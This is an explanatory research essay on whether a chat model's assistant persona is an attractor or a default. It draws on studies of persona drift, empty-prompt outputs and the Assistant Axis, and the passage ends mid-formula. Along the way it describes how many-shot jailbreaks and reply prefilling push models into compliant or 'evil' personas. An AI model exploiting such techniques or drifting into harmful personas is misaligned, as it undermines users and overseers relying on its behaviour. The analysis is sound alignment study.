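# Attractor or default: how to tell them apart in language model behaviour

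## What separates an attractor from a default

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. Its answers are nearly always courteous, informative and helpful. There are two possible explanations for this consistency. Assistant-like text may simply be the program's most probable output when nothing in the input points elsewhere, which would make it a default. Or something may draw conversations back to assistant-like text after they have left it. Mathematicians call a set of states with that property an attractor when they study dynamical systems, which are processes whose next state depends on their present one.

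An undisturbed conversation looks the same whether a chat model's usual character is an attractor or a default. If the model drifts into another character during a long conversation, the two accounts differ on whether it will return without help, how far it can drift before it stays there, and whether it recovers only once the text that caused the drift is gone.

### How a chat model produces text

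The program operates on tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its input at each step is the context, which is all the text available at that point, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. From the context the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the computation again. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of these systems might count as minds, the same fixed weights process every token, whether the user wrote it or the model generated it. The draw also depends on the temperature setting. It nearly always picks the most likely token at low temperature and picks unlikely ones more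 often at high temperature. Because the draw is random, two runs from the same context can produce quite different text.

Training happens in two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the program is good at predicting the next token in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. The resulting base model has no fixed character and will continue a forum argument as readily as a recipe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Given a transcript that alternates between a human and an "Assistant", it writes the Assistant's next turn. An early version of this method put fourteen helpful sample conversations before the user's question.

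In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model directly on such dialogues. This stage includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the replies that graders prefer. The character whose lines the model fills in is called the assistant persona.

The finished product still uses the dialogue format. Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's turn stops and the assistant's begins. Without the template, the model often stops behaving like an assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model continued the words as if they were a string inside a programming notebook, then produced the notebook's metadata instead of a poem.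 So assistant behaviour depends heavily on a cue, and an ordinary chat repeats that cue at every turn. Tests of whether the persona restores itself need to account for this, since the marker that starts each new assistant turn might be what restores it.

### A conversation as a random process

A conversation is a random process whose state is the context. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next except stored intermediate results, which the software can recompute from the same text. The model supplies the probabilities for the next output, and the update rule determines how that output becomes part of the next input. An ordinary chat appends each message and reply to a growing transcript. Other systems drop the oldest text when space runs out, or replace the whole context with the latest output. The process is a closed loop if the model's outputs feed into its later inputs, and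 an open loop if they don't. An experimenter who asks a hundred questions, each in a fresh conversation, is running an open loop. However consistent the answers are, they can't reveal a pull towards an attractor, because no answer affected the next.

Behaviour that people attribute to the model can come largely from the rule for updating its context. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini in loops of thirty steps, injected foreign text partway through, and checked whether the run finished in a different cluster of outputs from a matching undisturbed run. In loops where each output replaced the old context, nearly every run switched clusters when the injection overwrote that context. Only 12 to 32 percent switched when the model processed the injected text for one step without it becoming the next state, which suggests that the near-total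 switching came mostly from the overwriting.

He also measured the stochastic floor, the rate at which two identical, undisturbed runs diverge through sampling alone. It was about 35 percent in loops that build up a transcript. Runs with an injection switched at most about 67 percent of the time, so sampling alone could account for half or more of the apparent switches.

To follow a persona through this process, researchers reduce each reply to a number, x, which is higher for more assistant-like replies. It might be a rating from a second model, or it might be measured from the first model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing each token) along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. Either way, x is only a summary of the state, so two contexts with the same x can lead to quite different later replies.

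The default, or prior, is the behaviour a model is most likely to show given little or no context. An attractor is a set of states that a process moves toward from a range of starting points and returns to after being displaced. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, and the basin's width is how far one can push the process before it no longer returns. A perturbation is a deliberate push, made by inserting text or changing the model's activations.

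An attractor can be a family of states rather than a single point. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) treats each self-maintaining pattern, or "creature", in Lenia, a kind of artificial life simulation, as an attractor with a continuous family of states, because the creature can drift across the grid or rotate and still be the same creature. Likewise, an assistant can move from tax law to limericks without leaving its persona. The paper also distinguishes the whole basin from the part that one type of disturbance can explore. A persona might withstand insults but not an elaborate role-play, and a test that used only insults would miss that weakness.

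Three more terms describe how a process returns after a perturbation. A restoring force is a tendency to move back that depends on how far the process has moved. Washout is return that happens only because the perturbing text has left the context or lost its influence. Hysteresis is dependence on the direction of approach, so that the process leaves a state at one strength of push and returns to it at another.

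### Three small models of a push

The simplest account of a default makes each reply depend on a fixed level and on whatever the latest message is doing:

x(t) = m + b·u(t) + noise

Here m is the default level, u(t) is the push in the latest message at turn t, and b sets how strongly replies respond to it. The formula doesn't include the previous reply, x(t−1). Suppose m = 0 and a message drives x down to −4. If the next message is neutral, x returns immediately to 0, apart from noise. If the user keeps pushing, or if u stands for all the pushing text still in the context, x stays at −4 for as long as that text is there.

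The pull-back model makes the next reply depend on the last one:

x(t+1) = m + f·(x(t) − m) + noise, with f between 0 and 1

f is the share of a displacement that survives each turn. With f = 0.6, a displacement of −4 shrinks to −2.4, then −1.44, then −0.86. The message that caused the displacement changes x once, and later turns depend only on x, so x returns toward 0 even though the message is still in the transcript.

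The pull-back model differs from the default in that each reply keeps a trace of the previous displacement. Speed of return doesn't identify an attractor, because the pure default returns in one step, faster than any pull-back model with f above zero, and the pull-back model becomes the default as f falls to zero. The trace is also easy to misread, since an extreme score tends to be followed by a milder one even when successive scores are independent (regression to the mean). Distinguishing the trace from this effect requires a test on the slope that relates each displacement to the next change.

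A version with two basins also needs a boundary, which here is at −5. Above −5, the rule pulls x toward 0 as before. Below −5, it pulls x toward a second character at −10, again with f = 0.6. If a push takes x to −4, x returns toward 0, but if a push takes it to −6, it moves to −7.6, −8.56 and −9.14 and keeps approaching −10.

The same numbers also produce hysteresis. If the user applies a push of size h at every turn, the point where x settles in the upper basin shifts by h/(1 − f), or 2.5h, so a push slightly stronger than −2 carries x over the boundary. Once x has settled near −10, stopping the push leaves it in the lower basin. To get the assistant back, the user has to push the other way, at more than +2 a turn. In the default model, stopping the push is always enough to bring the assistant back.

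The third model drops the idea of a position and uses accumulated evidence instead. Treat the model as if it were inferring which character is speaking, and add up what the text says about that:

log-odds of the assistant = prior log-odds + evidence from every piece of text in the context

Log-odds are the logarithm of the assistant's probability divided by the alternative's. A value of 0 means the two are equally likely, 3 means the assistant has a probability of about 95 percent, and −1 means it has a probability of about 27 percent.

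This model has good experimental support as a description of how text in the context changes behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions the way, say, a psychopath or a narcissist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. The probability stayed low for a while, rose steeply, and levelled off, in the S-shaped curve that one gets when log-odds climb and probabilities follow. Their fitted formula for the log-odds of the new persona is

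b + a·s + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the prior, N the number of examples, γ the weight of the evidence, and α a discount that makes each further example count for less. The term a·s covers activation steering, the practice of adding a chosen direction to the model's activations with strength s, which in this account shifts the prior by a constant. Predictions on steering strengths held out from the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the new persona to overtake the old one, with a correlation of 0.97. The fit is to averages over many questions, and it covers two-way contests only.

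Suppose the assistant has prior log-odds of 3, and let x be the current log-odds minus 3, so that m is again 0. The same push, now a passage that changes the log-odds by −4, takes them to −1. If nothing later in the context gives evidence about who is speaking, x stays at −4 for as long as the passage remains there, as it would for a default while the push is still in the context.

The model's own replies may also count as evidence. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment is an open loop in which the sample answers came from existing datasets rather than from the model under test. Suppose a model weighs its own replies with perfect consistency, as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. Each reply in character makes the next one likelier, and every run ends up firmly in one persona or the other. But the average over many runs stays the same, because a forecast that could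 be expected to shift in a known direction would already be wrong. If the assistant persona starts at 27 percent, about 27 runs in a hundred finish as the assistant and 73 as something else. Earlier replies affect later ones in these runs, but there is no pull toward the assistant. A real pull would show as an average that climbs after the push with no new evidence from the user, which would mean that training has made assistant-like replies likelier than the text so far warrants.

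### Four conditions

The models disagree in four places, and together these make a usable standard for any claim that a behaviour is an attractor.

| Condition | Default | Pull-back | Evidence accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour depends on the model's own earlier output | No | Yes | Yes, if its replies count as evidence |
| Varied starting points converge | Only once the starting text is gone, and then at once | Yes, gradually, within a basin | Runs split between personas |
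| Behaviour returns while the perturbation is still present | No | Yes | Only where other text outweighs it |
| There is a boundary beyond which it does not return | No | With two basins, yes | A soft one, where the odds are even |

Dependence on the model's own output comes first because without it there is no process to have an attractor. Beckmann and Butlin have some direct evidence from a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, to speak as a conscious being rather than an assistant. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these stored results by about 15 percent along the assistant direction in a band of layers, only at the positions of the model's own past replies, and left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a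 "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. Over twelve further questions, a score running from 0 for pure assistant to 9 for the conscious character fell from 5.5 to 2.1. They call the result preliminary. The edit also adds assistant-like activations to all later processing that uses the stored results, so part of the effect could be ordinary steering by an indirect route. Still, the result suggests that a model's past replies help maintain its present persona, which the default model rules out and the other two allow.

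Convergence from varied starts helps distinguish an attractor from a default only if it happens while the openings can still influence the conversation. Once the openings have left the context, a plain default also brings every conversation to the same place. A chain of retellings can slide toward a model's prior for much the same reason.

The third condition excludes washout, and Kaplanski's loops show how much it matters. In one protocol he kept only the latest 12,000 characters of the transcript, so the injected text had usually dropped out before the final measurement. With an injection of 400 tokens, about 36 percent of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. In a second protocol he kept the whole transcript, and the share of runs that left and stayed out passed 50 percent at around 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 percent by 1,500. Much of the apparent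 resilience in the first protocol therefore came from losing the injected text. Washout may not explain all of it, because at the larger doses in the second protocol about 96 percent of runs moved when the injection arrived, so about a fifth were back in their original cluster at the end with the injected text still in the context. Some of those will have returned by chance, since undisturbed runs also often move between clusters.

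A boundary is the most demanding condition and the only one a true attractor might fail, since its basin could cover every starting point. The condition matters most for the claim that a model has several stable characters with edges between them. To find the boundary, researchers increase the push until the model stops recovering, then show that it does not return to its earlier behaviour after they remove the push.

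Researchers often use attractor terms more loosely than this. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "attractor-like basins" for the regions where self-play conversations, in which a model talks to another instance of itself, repeatedly end up. Those are endpoints, whereas a basin in the strict sense is a set of starting points. Attractors would produce recurring endpoints that differ from model to model, but so would different defaults in each model.

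Beckmann and Butlin come closer to the strict sense. They count a region as a basin if the model tends to converge on it and resists leaving. They are most confident that the assistant is a basin, because post-training concentrates the model's behaviour there and the model leaves only under conversational pressure. But a default would behave the same way, since in the default model x stays at m until some u moves it.

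They also propose a second basin, an "evil" persona, partly because fine-tuning on different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and extreme sports, leads models to much the same persona. This convergence is between training runs, which change m, so it provides little evidence about the path of a conversation after training. They also cite a more relevant finding by Ududec and colleagues, that a model which has entered the evil persona during a conversation is hard to steer back. This looks like hysteresis, but plain evidence accumulation would also make a model hard to steer back when its context is full of villainous replies.

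### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah published the most developed account on the default side in February 2026. They present it as a synthesis of ideas that others had been discussing for years. Its central claim is that a language model is like an author who can write a vast range of characters, and that the assistant is one of them.

In its formal version, *the persona selection model* starts from a distribution over personas that the model learned in pre-training, including rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the weight of the hypotheses that would have predicted its reply and lowers the weight of the others. This narrows the distribution, and the conversation narrows it again at runtime. On this view, many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the context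 with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, succeed because they supply overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

The persona selection model is the accumulation model with a strong prior, and it has no force that pulls a conversation back. A persona persists because the evidence favours it, and a conversation that has gone astray recovers only if later text shifts the evidence back. The language model's own output counts as evidence too. Marks and colleagues note that if someone writes the first words of the reply for it, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", it tends to carry on helping, because that is the consistent continuation. To support a rival account with a real restoring force, researchers would have to show recovery where the persona selection model predicts continued drift.

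Some of their own observations show that the assistant's influence extends beyond its cue. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the human's turn, in which a coin flip would decide between a pleasant probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued with the outcome that led to the pleasant task 88 percent of the time and with the other 1 percent of the time. Across fifty variants, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model typically split about evenly between the two. In another test, they gave the model a document with no chat formatting that opened as instructions for making anthrax, and it immediately changed the subject every time.

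A default strong enough to override the opening of the document would produce the same behaviour as in the second case. The model seems to return while the perturbation is still present, but it had not yet written anything, so it had no displacement of its own to correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model generates, which would be a broader default.

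They do not claim that their account is complete, that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts, or that a model never falls out of character. They cite an experiment by Nasr and colleagues in which a chat model, asked to repeat a word such as "company" over and over, eventually began producing text resembling its pre-training data. The model's own output led it out of the persona, without further prompting from the user.

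### The Markov-chain objection

There is a formal reason to doubt that a chat model can have attractors in the strict sense. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a model's vocabulary and its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take as input, are both finite. The number of possible contexts is therefore finite too, though very large. Since the next context depends only on the present one, the model is a Markov chain, a random process with no memory beyond its current state. Once the window is full, each step adds a token at the end and drops the oldest.

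*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) sets up simpler word-sequence models in the same way and states that such a chain has a single long-run distribution if every context can be reached from every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Language models meet both conditions when the temperature is above zero, because the function that turns their raw scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. With a window of K tokens, the right K draws can turn any full context into any other. Zekri and colleagues conclude that there is one stationary distribution, which is the same for every prompt. No push is therefore irreversible, because the model can eventually cross any boundary. The same is true of the two-basin model above if its noise has no upper limit.

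The reply is that convergence takes too long to matter. The proof bounds the distance from the stationary distribution by (1 − 2ε) raised to roughly the number of windows of text generated, where ε is the probability of the least likely passage from one full context to another in K steps. If the rarest token always had a one-in-a-million chance and the window held only a thousand tokens, ε could be as small as 10^−6000, and the bound would become useful only after some 10^6000 windows. That is a worst case, and real convergence could be far quicker. But even a tiny model can converge slowly. Zekri and colleagues trained one on strings of zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens. It reached its long-run distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

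Probability theorists call behaviour metastable if it lasts a long time but not for ever. *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains* (2014) defines a metastable chain as one that looks settled within a small part of its state space over short periods and makes rare, fast jumps between such parts over longer ones. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* requires that leaving a region typically take far longer than settling down within it. Both works assume chains with a single long-run distribution, so the theorem about language models is compatible with the existence of metastable personas.

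Metastability is enough for any practical claim. A user who wants to know whether an assistant will recover by the end of the afternoon doesn't need to know how it will behave after 10^6000 windows. Most chats also finish before the theorem applies. While a transcript is still growing toward the limit, which is 128,000 tokens for gpt-4o-mini, each context is a state the process will never revisit. Anything that recurs in such a conversation must be a feature of the replies, such as x. The theorem's premise can also fail. Many deployed systems cut off the least likely tokens before sampling, and some always take the top one. Setting some probabilities to exactly zero may permanently close off parts of the state space, and a model could then have attractors in the strict sense.

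Because of this objection, anyone who calls the assistant an attractor still has to say over what length of conversation the claim holds. *Metastable Markov chains* (2018) notes that the same chain can have several metastable descriptions, with hops between shallow valleys on one time scale and between deeper ones on a much longer scale. Similarly, a persona that holds for thirty turns may not hold for three thousand.

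## What models write when asked almost nothing

The most direct way to find a model's default is to give it as little text as possible, let it write, and repeat this many times. Kwon and Zou (2026) did this on a large scale in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They wrote 36 openings that name no topic, six in each of six styles. Some are conversational ("Actually,"), some begin a train of thought ("Let's think step by step."), some could begin a research paper ("This article presents"), and the barest are punctuation marks. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, so each model received only the opening.

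The study tested sixteen models from four families: GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open models), DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote 16,000 texts at temperature 1, 256,000 in all. Each text continued until the model ended it or the text reached 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the sixteen, then labelled every text by subject.

The model families wrote about different subjects. Programming made up 27.1 percent of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics 24.6 percent. Together, those two subjects made up 22.7 percent of Qwen's texts and 19.9 percent of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least technical material, and its most common subject was literature, at 9.1 percent. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6 percent of its texts and GPT-OSS in less than 0.05 percent. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The original labels came from a GPT-OSS model, which might have been biased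 when labelling GPT-OSS texts, so Kwon and Zou had a Claude and a Gemini model relabel about an eighth of the collection. The new labels matched the originals in 72 to 75 percent of cases, and the differences between families remained.

These figures estimate a starting distribution, which is the range of texts a model produces from a neutral opening and how often it produces each. This distribution can be very broad. Llama's most common subject, for example, accounts for less than a tenth of its texts. In the previous section's formulas, the starting distribution corresponds to m and the scatter around it.

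Kwon and Zou do not estimate f, the share of a displacement that survives each turn. Suppose one model is a pure default whose scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, and a second has f = 0.6 and receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each turn. Left alone, the second model's scores also scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, because 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25. If we took one score from each of many separate runs, both models would give the same histogram. A push to −4 would distinguish them, but Kwon and Zou had no reason to push the models, since they wanted to know what models write when left alone.

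All 36 openings were chosen to be neutral, so they amount to roughly one starting point. Their style still affected the subject of the text. Research-paper-style openings led more often to medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming consistently ranked among the most common subjects after the conversational, step-by-step and punctuation openings. The results therefore show no sign of different starts converging on one subject, but this is a weak test. Each text received a single label, so we can't tell whether two texts grew more alike toward the end, and the opening stayed in the context throughout.

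### Three kinds of empty input

Researchers describe several different inputs as "nothing", and a model may respond to each in its own way.

An empty prompt contains only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model has only a few such tokens. With no text to continue, the model has to choose both a kind of document and a subject. Kwon and Zou's punctuation marks are close to an empty prompt, but "This study analyzes" already implies an academic paper.

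When a user sends an empty message through a chat template, the model still receives the template's markers, and some software adds more text. For example, the tokenizer of Dream-7B, an open model described in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), by default inserts "You are a helpful assistant." before the user's message, for both the base and tuned versions of the model. An experimenter who sends an empty message through that software and gets an offer of help has learned very little about what the model does without a cue.

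A vague request inside a template is different because it gives the assistant something to answer. When Kwon and Zou put openings such as "Let's think step by step." into a standard template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, the same words could lead to a story or a programming problem.

### The template as evidence for an assistant

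*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how much the markers convey. Given only the markers that open a user's turn, Llama-3-Instruct models wrote plausible user requests. When the markers that open the assistant's turn were added, the same models answered those requests. Xu and colleagues repeated this to produce 4 million pairs of requests and answers, which they used to train other models. Requests for information made up over half of the larger model's set, followed by requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

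A chat model given almost no input can write as the user rather than the assistant. The chat template is evidence that the text is a chat, and the last marker indicates whose turn comes next. The model writes as the assistant when that marker is the assistant's, which is always the case when a user presses "send".

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) traced where such text comes from. Developers typically introduce the chat template's special tokens only in post-training, so a model's training data contains them almost entirely around post-training examples. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million texts from an end-of-text marker followed by the opening of a user's turn, then searched the post-training data for the example closest in meaning to each. Many of the matches were near copies. One generated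 arithmetic problem had the same numbers as a training example but different wrong answer choices.

In the evidence-accumulation model, this can be written as one more term in the sum. Suppose that without a template the log-odds of the assistant are −2, a probability of about 12 percent, and that the markers add 5. The total is 3, the prior used in the earlier worked example. Most of the apparent disposition to be an assistant would then be a response to the markers. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody in this line of work has measured the two terms separately.

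Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured how much the template narrows a model's output. They gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without it, across nine tasks such as finishing a story or recommending a book. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for random news 1,024 times, the plain instruction produced stories about sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated version produced overwhelmingly science stories.

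Yun and colleagues also varied parts of the template. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones in the same layout recovered only a little variety. Plain-text labels for the user and assistant, without special tokens, still produced clearly less varied output than the bare instruction did. A dialogue layout is therefore enough to have some effect, which makes sense given how many transcripts there are in pre-training data. However, they measured variety rather than persona, and a narrow range of outputs need not be typical of an assistant.

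The user's marker is less likely to make a model write as the user once an assistant has already replied. When Xu and colleagues extended their method to later turns, the model, especially the smaller one, occasionally failed to write as the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in the role. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) studied the effect in eleven open models by having each one answer a question, then opening a user's turn and letting the model continue. At temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely token, most models rarely wrote a real follow-up. Instead, they repeated the original question, produced planning notes or carried on as the assistant.

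This result could reflect a pull toward the assistant, with the user's marker as the push. But accumulated evidence would predict the same result, because the answer just before the marker is a long passage of assistant text. Repeating the question may be plain copying. The result also depends on sampling. After school-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B went from no real follow-ups at temperature 0 to 22 percent at temperature 1. A model's most likely continuation can therefore differ from much of what it writes under ordinary sampling, so researchers who report a default have to say which of the two they mean.

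### Base and tuned models

All sixteen of Kwon and Zou's models had been through post-training, so their topic shares don't separate what a model learned from books and web pages from what it learned as an assistant. One would separate the two by comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same input.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which built machine-written counterparts to existing collections of English and Czech texts, includes an informal comparison of this kind. Base models continued a source text when given only its first part. Tuned models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it, unless a system prompt told them to continue. The paper attributes this to the models' default assistant persona, and the behaviour does fit a default. However, the observation was made while setting up the work, and the paper gives no rates. The tuned models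 presumably also had a chat format that the base models lacked, since they took system prompts.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much tuning narrows a model's choice of next token. They used the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuning lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as a factor of ten at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 60 billion plausible openings and the tuned model about six.

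The tuned models again had their official templates and the base models did not, and Yun and colleagues' results suggest that the template accounts for some of the gap. Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by changing only the text. They started a base model's reply with a few words typical of a tuned model, such as "Sure", and its branching factor fell as well. They suggest that tuning mostly steers a model into a narrow kind of text that the base model could already write. On that reading, much of the assistant's consistency comes from its first few words. This explanation requires a strong default at the start and ordinary continuation afterwards, but no tendency for the reply to return if it strays.

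### Openings and endings

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor often falls as a text goes on, in both base and tuned models. They substituted opening passages to separate this decline from the effect of tuning, and concluded that it comes largely from the model conditioning on its own output. A model three paragraphs into a ghost story has far fewer plausible next sentences than it had at the start. So text from late in a run can differ from text at the beginning even if nobody intervenes.

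Kwon and Zou's repetitive texts are an extreme case. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5 percent of the output. Overall, 6.8 percent of texts were degenerate, with rates ranging from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek to 10.3 percent for Qwen. The share is presumably higher among long texts, because a text of two sentences ends before repetition can set in. The repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average for DeepSeek and after 6,000 to 7,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS, which is more than a thousand words of normal writing. Over 96 percent of the degenerate texts kept repeating until they reached the token limit.

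The loops look more like attractors than anything else in this collection does. The opening contains nothing like the repeated phrase, so the model's own output must sustain it. The pure default model can't account for this, but accumulated evidence can, because every repeat makes another more likely.

The sampling method may also have helped keep the loops going. Kwon and Zou drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. Once the next token of a loop has a probability above 0.9, this rule discards every alternative, so the text can't leave the loop by chance while that lasts. To test whether a loop is an attractor, someone would have to interrupt it with an unrelated sentence and see whether the old phrase comes back. Yang and colleagues did inject unexpected text into their runs, and the branching factor rose locally. This shows that new text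 can reopen a narrowed range of options, but the model could then narrow again around a completely different subject.

Some of the loops consist of assistant talk, even though no template was present. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appear in 27.8 percent of Qwen's stuck texts and 26.9 percent of GPT-OSS's, but in only 0.6 percent of DeepSeek's. One GPT-OSS text ended in a repeating exchange of thanks and offers of further help. Stuck texts with such phrases make up about 3 percent of all Qwen's texts, so they are not the usual outcome. Some of the phrases, such as "best regards", also appear in letters and web pages.

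None of this appears in the topic shares, because Kwon and Zou cut each text at the point where the repetition began before labelling it. That was reasonable for a study of subjects, but it removes the endings that matter most here. Behaviour that never appears at the start of a text can still dominate in the long run. Suppose no text begins in a loop, but in every 500 tokens 2 percent of the texts not yet looping fall into a loop and never leave. After 4,000 tokens about 15 percent are looping, and after 50,000 about 87 percent, yet a researcher who sampled only the openings would never see a loop.

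The two therefore need separate measurements, taken at fixed positions in the same runs. Researchers also have to track the runs that stop early, since the texts that reach 4,000 tokens may have been unusual from the beginning. Similarly, when copies of a model talk to each other for a long time, a striking final state may have little to do with how either copy would normally begin.

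## How far the assistant persona moves during a conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to calculate a score for each reply, which is the x in the earlier formulas. They tracked this score in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three stayed near their usual character while helping with code, but moved well away from it in emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The data contain some hints about whether anything pulls the models back, but a plain default could produce most of these hints.

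### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts). The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. Different characters would answer these questions differently. One question, for example, was how they view people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged how fully each reply played its role, and the researchers dropped roles that the first model rarely managed to play.

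For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies that passed. This gave a role vector, a list of several thousand numbers that describes the model's typical internal state in that role. They made one more vector from replies the model gave as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between that vector and the average role:

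axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto this axis. The higher the value, the more the model's internal state resembles its state when it answers as itself rather than when it role-plays.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the researchers needed evidence that the axis matters. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors. Bards and ghosts lay at one end of that direction and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant almost at the reviewers' end. The direction closely matched the axis in all three models. The researchers also tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing activations away from the assistant end. When Qwen is told to act as a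 debugger and asked its name, it normally answers "Qwen". After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. The base version of Gemma has nearly the same main direction as the post-trained version, and pushing base models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character from those the model learned in pretraining.

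The axis misses much of the variation in a model's activations. Even all the persona directions together account for only 19 to 34 percent of it across ordinary chat replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale and doesn't claim that it is the one true assistant direction. It also finds that some internal features that separate the assistant from role-play are even more active when a model writes stories. A low score may therefore partly mean that the model is writing fiction.

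### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had a stronger model simulate the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI) and generated twenty topics per profile, which made 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, and the model under test had no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case the results depended on which model simulated the user.

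In coding and writing, the models mostly stayed within the assistant's range, with slight drift. In therapy and philosophy, they ended much further from the assistant persona, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in philosophy. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

A default could produce these curves if the user's messages grew more intense during the conversation. Some of the gap between domains was also present from the first turn. When the researchers scored the conversations with the main role direction instead of the axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations started low rather than sinking. Some writing conversations started low and then rose, which they interpret as a shift back toward the assistant. But a model with no memory of its earlier replies would show the same rise if the user first asked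 for a gothic opening and then for help trimming it.

The simulated users weren't neutral either, since they were told the purpose of the exercise was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Real users of a coding assistant presumably do less to provoke such behavior, though they may talk to the assistant for much longer.

The assistant persona is less stable in long coding sessions than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long sessions where models work on code as agents, and extended the test to 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted a lot and others barely at all. The drift started almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others, and it mainly affected their tone and how they described themselves. Compaction, in which software replaces old parts of the context with a summary, did not reliably reset it. That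 counts against simple washout, although a summary may preserve enough of the session to keep the drift going. A short anchoring message moved all the models back toward their usual assistant style, but because this recovery needed new input, it isn't evidence that they would have returned without help.

### What the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by comparing each reply with the user message just before it. They turned each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a linear regression to about 15,000 messages per model. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in the change in position from the previous reply.

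Replies were assistant-like after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. They were least assistant-like after emotional disclosures, requests for a distinctive literary voice, and demands that the model describe its own experience. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on its previous position.

The default model from the first section could produce both figures. Suppose a reply's position depends on the latest message and on chance:

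x(t) = s(t) + e(t)

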